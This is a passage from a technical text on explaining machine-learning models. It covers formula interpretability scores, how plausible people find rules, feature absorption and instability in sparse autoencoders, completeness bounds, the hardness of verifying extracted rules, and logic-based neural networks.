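| sin(cos(x)) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.2 |

The shortest formula has the lowest score. This supports Aldeia and de França's complaint that length alone is a poor measure of interpretability, and suggests that a symbolic regression program should penalize a nested sine far more than an extra addition. Virgolin and colleagues tried this on 13 datasets, using their score as a goal in an evolutionary search. At comparable points on the trade-off with accuracy, its formulas were at least as accurate as those from a search that minimized size.

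The two experiments with formulas gave conflicting results for weighted sums. Virgolin and colleagues' model ranks the sum of five variables slightly above sin(x) + cos(y), but the sum was among the hardest formulas in the memory test. Both results can be right, because a long sum is easy to work through term by term while looking at it but hard to remember. Which result matters more depends on whether the reader wants to check one case or understand the model.

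The score is only a rough guide, since it explains about half of the variation between groups of formulas. Most respondents were comfortable with mathematics, because Virgolin and colleagues advertised the survey to university departments and on a mathematics forum, as well as on Twitter. The score also does not depend on what the variables mean. Both weight / (height × height) and age / (income × income) score 77.1, although the second has no recognisable meaning.

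### Rules that people find convincing

People can apply a rule correctly without believing it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim therefore distinguish comprehensibility, which they measure by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model, from plausibility, which is how likely people are to accept it. They studied plausibility in a series of online experiments with 390 participants.

In one experiment, participants compared 158 pairs of rules. Each pair had a short rule and a longer one that applied to about the same number of cases. In the mushroom data, the short rule "if the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous" covers 2,160 mushrooms, and a rule with five conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, covers 2,192.

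The table shows the correlation between a rule's length and people's preference for it. A positive number means that they preferred longer rules.

| Dataset | Correlation | After testing that people understood "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | not reported |
| Films | −0.01 | not reported |

People preferred longer rules on two datasets and had no clear preference on the other two, traffic accidents and films, where the correlations could be due to chance. Doctors in a 1993 study by Kononenko likewise rejected the rules from a decision tree program for being too short.

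One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy. In a well-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who cared about social justice, and 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Extra conditions can make a description sound more typical while making it less likely to be true.

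People may also misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues, whereas AND in a rule requires both conditions to hold. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim therefore repeated the experiment with new participants, who first had to notice when a rule's conditions could not all be true at once. The preference for longer rules disappeared for rules about cities but remained for rules about mushrooms.

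Without the questions about "and", 11% of people failed the entry test for cities and 13% failed it for mushrooms. With them, 31% and 44% failed. Some may have overlooked the contradiction, but many people apparently don't read AND as a logician does. Nearly every rule with more than one literal depends on AND. A derived feature that replaces several literals with one would remove some of these ANDs from the rule, but they may reappear in the feature's definition.

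Readers also tend to ignore coverage. In another experiment, participants saw how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. For example, one rule was right for 52% of 995 films and another for 53% of 55 films. Preferences correlated with the percentage (0.24) but showed no clear relation to the number of films. Methods such as Anchors report both precision and coverage, but a reader may notice only the precision and assume that a rule describes far more of the model than it does.

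A convincing explanation can do harm. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and others of clinical decision support, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Familiar feature names carry a similar risk. A rule for recognizing bedrooms that mentions a bed seems so sensible that readers have little reason to check whether the filter named "bed" responds to striped cloth instead.

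## How can one tell whether such a rule is faithful to the model?

A rule on original features can misstate a model only by giving a different output, but a rule on learned features can also misstate it by describing a feature wrongly. Suppose the rule "if unit 17 > 0.6, deny" explains a loan network, and somebody has described unit 17 as "the loan is large for the income". The rule may not match the network's decisions, or the description may be wrong about when unit 17 is active. An applicant sees only the rule in words, so either error misleads them about the network.

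### How the two errors add up

Suppose a rule with three hidden predicates matches the network on 95% of inputs, and each predicate's description matches the predicate on 90%. Out of 20 inputs, the rule is then wrong about one and each description is wrong about two. In the worst case, these seven errors fall on seven different inputs and each one changes the answer. The explanation in words then agrees with the network on only 13 of the 20 inputs:

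1 − 0.05 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.65.

If the errors are independent, the share of inputs with no error is 0.95 × 0.90³ = 0.69. Adding predicates makes both figures worse.

| Predicates in the rule | Guaranteed agreement | Inputs without any error, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 86% |
| 3 | 65% | 69% |
| 5 | 45% | 56% |
| 10 | none | 33% |

The true agreement can be higher, because some errors in the descriptions don't change the rule's answer. If a rule joins three predicates with AND and the first description correctly gives "false", the answer is "no" even if the other two descriptions are wrong. The simplest way to measure the true agreement is to replace the predicates with their descriptions and compare the resulting rule's answers with the network's.

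Percentages like these make the description of a rare feature look more accurate than it is, as fidelity did for the rules about the rare "atheism" topic. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that even the reliably recurring features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on GPT-2 were active on an average of only 0.44% of tokens. The description "never active" would be correct for such a feature on 99.6% of tokens. Even the F1 score helps only if the test includes enough near misses.

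In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, for SAE features that detect a token's first letter. A description of the feature for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The feature was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it detected something closer to "a b near the start". Across 36 SAEs, the best candidate feature closely matched its letter in only 5% of cases.

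### Does the model use the feature?

A rule can have high fidelity on test data even when the network does not use the feature in the rule. In the tiny loan network, "age ≤ 41.5" matched every decision on six applicants although age had no effect. Testing more applicants would have revealed the rule's error, but when a rule uses a hidden unit, even unlimited data may not help. Suppose the network has a second hidden unit, k, that computes loan − 0.3 × income just as h does but has an output weight of zero. The rule "deny if k > 0" then matches the network on every possible input, even though k has no effect on the network's decisions.

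To tell the two units apart, the analyst can intervene by setting one to 0, leaving the other alone, and running the rest of the network.

| Applicant | h and k | Normal output | Output with h set to 0 | Output with k set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | deny | grant | deny |
| B | −5.4 | grant | grant | grant |
| C | 1.2 | deny | grant | deny |

Editing the input tests whether an explanation predicts how the network responds. Changing an applicant's age from 38 to 50 doesn't change the decision, so the age rule is wrong. Reducing the loan changes both h and k, so it can't show which one the network uses, but it does test the explanation as a whole. Swapping one attribute in the bird pictures was a test of this kind, and most concept models failed to detect the swap.

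Interventions can mislead too. If the network denied a loan whenever h or k was above 0, and both were above 0 for an applicant, switching off either one alone would not change the decision, although the network uses both. Setting h to 0 while k stays at 5.4 also creates a combination that no real applicant produces, and a larger network might respond to it in ways unrelated to its normal behaviour.

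Scores that summarise many interventions can be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined two widely used scores that switch off SAE features and measure the effect on simple classifiers. When Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds, one version of the first score had a standard deviation of 23% of its mean. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. A third score that also uses interventions varied by only 0.2%, so the problem seems to be the design of the two scores rather than the use of interventions.

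### Features that stay silent

Switching features off also revealed a systematic error in feature descriptions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B, number 6510, that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to forms of "short", activated instead.

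The researchers then measured how strongly the model preferred the right first letter by subtracting the average score of the other 25 letters from the score of "S". At the word "short", switching off feature 1085 reduced this preference far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the part of feature 1085 that points in the "starts with S" direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So on this word, feature 1085 supplied the first letter as well as the word's identity.

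Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and prove that SAE training favors it whenever one property implies another. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE can reconstruct the sum exactly with two features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2, or with a single feature that points halfway between the two directions and has a strength of √2 (about 1.41). The second option has a lower penalty for active features, but it requires the "starts with S" feature to be off on "short".

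In a rule, the literal "feature 6510 is active" therefore means "starts with S, except for 'short' and any other absorbed words". *SAEBench* (2025) describes a feature of this kind that is active on all but an arbitrary 5% of words starting with S.

Adding the absorbing features to the rule with OR would only partly repair it. In one SAE that Zhang and colleagues studied, the main feature for "s" missed 682 tokens. A feature for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of them, but it was also active on "estanding". Most absorbing features represented words or word stems, and each accounted for about 1% of the main feature's misses. A full repair would therefore take dozens of extra literals, some of which would incorrectly match other words.

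Chanin and colleagues measured absorption as a share of the words whose first letter a simple classifier could read from the activations. A word counted if the main features for its letter did not activate and one other feature clearly supplied the letter. The rate rose when an SAE had more features and when it allowed fewer to be active at once. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it leaves out words where several features together supply the letter or where the main feature is only weakened.

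Allowing more active features reduces absorption but makes the features less precise. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a general feature was active when a more specific one was. As SAEs became denser, the share rose from 41% to 91% and then to 99%, but at 99% the features were so broad that they responded to unrelated things. Chanin and colleagues saw the same trade-off. Letter features in sparse SAEs were precise but missed many words, while those in dense SAEs caught most of the right words along with many wrong ones. Designing an SAE to have a hierarchy of general and specific features hasn't solved absorption either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) found that absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies in SAEs trained on images.

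### Would another run find the same features?

A feature may also appear in only one training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. A rule about a feature they did not share would have no counterpart in another run.

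Two SAEs can disagree like this even if both copy the activations perfectly. Take the activation (2, 1).

| | Its features | How it rebuilds (2, 1) | Left after switching off (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Second SAE | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both SAEs use two features, so they are equally sparse. They share the feature (1, 0), but switching it off has a different effect in each. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) warn anyone who edits a model through its concepts about this consequence in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*.

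They also show when the features are unique, apart from their order and scale. Suppose every activation is a weighted sum of at most s feature directions. The features are unique if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, meaning no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, s is 2, so any four directions would have to be independent, which is impossible in two dimensions. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, which is enough for 128 independent directions, so an SAE with 64 active features could meet the condition. But ordinary SAE training does not enforce it, and real activations may not be sparse sums of features.

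Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial reply. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature of one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others on average. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. The recurring, or stable, features also mattered more to the model's predictions. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one, but this still harmed predictions much less than switching off the stable ones. Automatic explanations of the unstable features mentioned a "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the stable ones.

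As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. The two SAEs in the table similarly both cover the whole plane, but with different pairs of directions. It therefore makes sense to build rules from features that recur across several runs, just as one would prefer metafeatures that survive resampling. Recurring features can still be affected by absorption, though, because training rewards it in every run.

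### Do the concepts contain enough information?

A set of features can also leave out something the model needs. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, put a limit on how much is missing. Their analysis covers any method that rewrites activations as concept strengths and then rebuilds the activations from them, as an SAE does. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The fidelity error is the change in the network's output when it runs on the rebuilt ones. The completeness error is the smallest error that any function of the concept strengths could achieve in predicting the output. They prove that

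completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. If the rest of the network is a weighted sum with weights 3 and 4, L is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A reconstruction error of (0.06, 0.08) has a length of 0.1 and changes the output by 0.5, the most that the bound allows. An error of (0.08, −0.06) is just as long but changes the output by 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.

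In tests on the image network ResNet-50, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it at an earlier point. The bound overestimated the error because most reconstruction errors lay in directions that have little effect on the output.

A small completeness error is still weak support for a rule. The guarantee applies to exact concept strengths, while a rule keeps only whether each strength is above a threshold. Both SAEs in the table above rebuild (2, 1) perfectly, so completeness does not distinguish them. Kůr and colleagues also stress that their guarantees do not cover what the concepts mean. Leakage can even make a list of concepts more complete, because the leaked information counts toward completeness.

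### Proving a rule for every input

All these tests use a sample of inputs, so a rule that passes them may still fail on other inputs. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to decide whether a rule holds for every possible input to a ReLU network, in which each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The problem is co-NP-complete for rules with single-column thresholds, oblique rules and m-of-n rules. A single run of the network can confirm a counterexample, which disproves the rule, but every known method that is guaranteed to prove a true rule takes exponential time in the worst case.

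Checking a rule can take a long time because there are so many combinations of active and inactive units. Once an analyst fixes which units are active, the network reduces to weighted sums, and a computer can quickly find a counterexample or show that none exists for that combination. But 20 hidden units have about a million combinations, and 100 have about 10³⁰. An oblique condition only adds another weighted sum to each of these small problems, so it doesn't move the task into a harder complexity class. Ease of checking is therefore no reason to restrict rules to single columns. Wurm considers only conditions on the input, but the same reasoning should apply to a hidden predicate such as "unit 17 > 0.6", which is also a condition on a weighted sum once the active units are fixed.

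Checking a rule can be hard even when the rule is short. Wurm's proof turns any logic puzzle of a standard hard type into a network whose output can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1", so all the difficulty comes from the network. These are worst cases. Particular rules can be much easier to check, such as the digit rule that Marabou proved in seconds.

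Wurm also proves that no finite set of these rules can determine the exact numerical output of a ReLU network at every input, unless the output is constant. Suppose a network outputs its input x. The rule "if x is between 0.4 and 0.5, the output is between 0.4 and 0.5" is true of this network, but also of one whose output differs slightly from x but stays in that range. More rules can narrow the range, but no finite number can reduce it to a single value at every input. The proof relies on outputs that vary continuously, so it does not apply to yes-or-no decisions. For example, the rule "Deny if loan > 0.3 × income, otherwise grant" determines the tiny loan network's decision for every applicant.

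### Networks that are already formulas

Another option is to train a network from which a person can read an exact formula, so that nobody has to prove that the two agree. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with a logic in which truth values range from 0 to 1:

NOT a = 1 − a
a AND b = max(0, a + b − 1)
a OR b = min(1, a + b).

To compute an AND or an OR exactly, a network unit must add up its inputs with weights of −1, 0 or 1, add a bias, and cut off the result at 0 and 1. If p inputs have a weight of 1 and n have a weight of −1, a bias of 1 − p makes the unit an AND and a bias of n makes it an OR. Inputs with a weight of −1 appear in the formula with a NOT.

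Suppose "large loan" has a truth value of 0.9 and "high income" has a truth value of 0.4, and the unit gives them weights of 1 and −1. With a bias of 0, the unit outputs 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is the value of "large loan AND NOT high income". With a bias of 1, the sum is 1.5, which the unit caps at 1, the value of "large loan OR NOT high income".

If every unit meets these conditions, the formula has 100% fidelity on all inputs. It also refers only to the network's inputs, so there are no hidden units to describe. Description errors would return if those inputs were themselves learned features, such as a score for "black wings".

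Leandro extends the method to deeper networks by adding connections that skip a layer. The unit that joins such a connection to the main path has two inputs, each with weight 1, so it computes AND if its bias is −1 and OR if its bias is 0. This holds whatever the skipped layer computes, but the complete formula is exact only if the units inside that layer also meet the conditions.

Training such a network is difficult. Leandro tried three methods on six small datasets, with ten runs each. Two of the methods always produced whole-number weights, but usually in combinations that match no single AND or OR, so the formula was again only an approximation. The third produced whole-number weights in all ten runs on one dataset but in none on another. On the heart disease data, the three methods averaged 57.0%, 60.7% and 60.0% accuracy, while calling every patient healthy would have scored 60.7%.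 Leandro highlights a heart disease formula that was right for 85.0% of patients, but it cannot come from the ten runs in the comparison, because the method that produced it scored 60.0% in all of them.

Leandro reports only one formula that needed no approximation. It is for MONK-3, an artificial problem about robots, and amounts to "neither an octagonal body nor a blue jacket". It was right on 97.2% of the 432 test cases. Leandro attributes the remaining errors to noise in the data, but only the training examples in MONK-3 contain noise. The correct rule also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword, whatever their body shape. The formula wrongly rejects the 12 test cases (2.8%) that have a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body. Because the formula is perfectly faithful to the network, these errors show that the network learned only part of the correct rule.

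The architecture has other limitations. No single unit can give income a weight of 0.3, so even the tiny loan network's rule would need several units. The AND of two statements that are each half true is 0, which can surprise readers. The experiments cover only yes-or-no classification, and the training method that found the exact formula becomes impractical for very large networks. The approach also cannot explain a network that a bank already uses, because the weights of an ordinary network do not meet the conditions.
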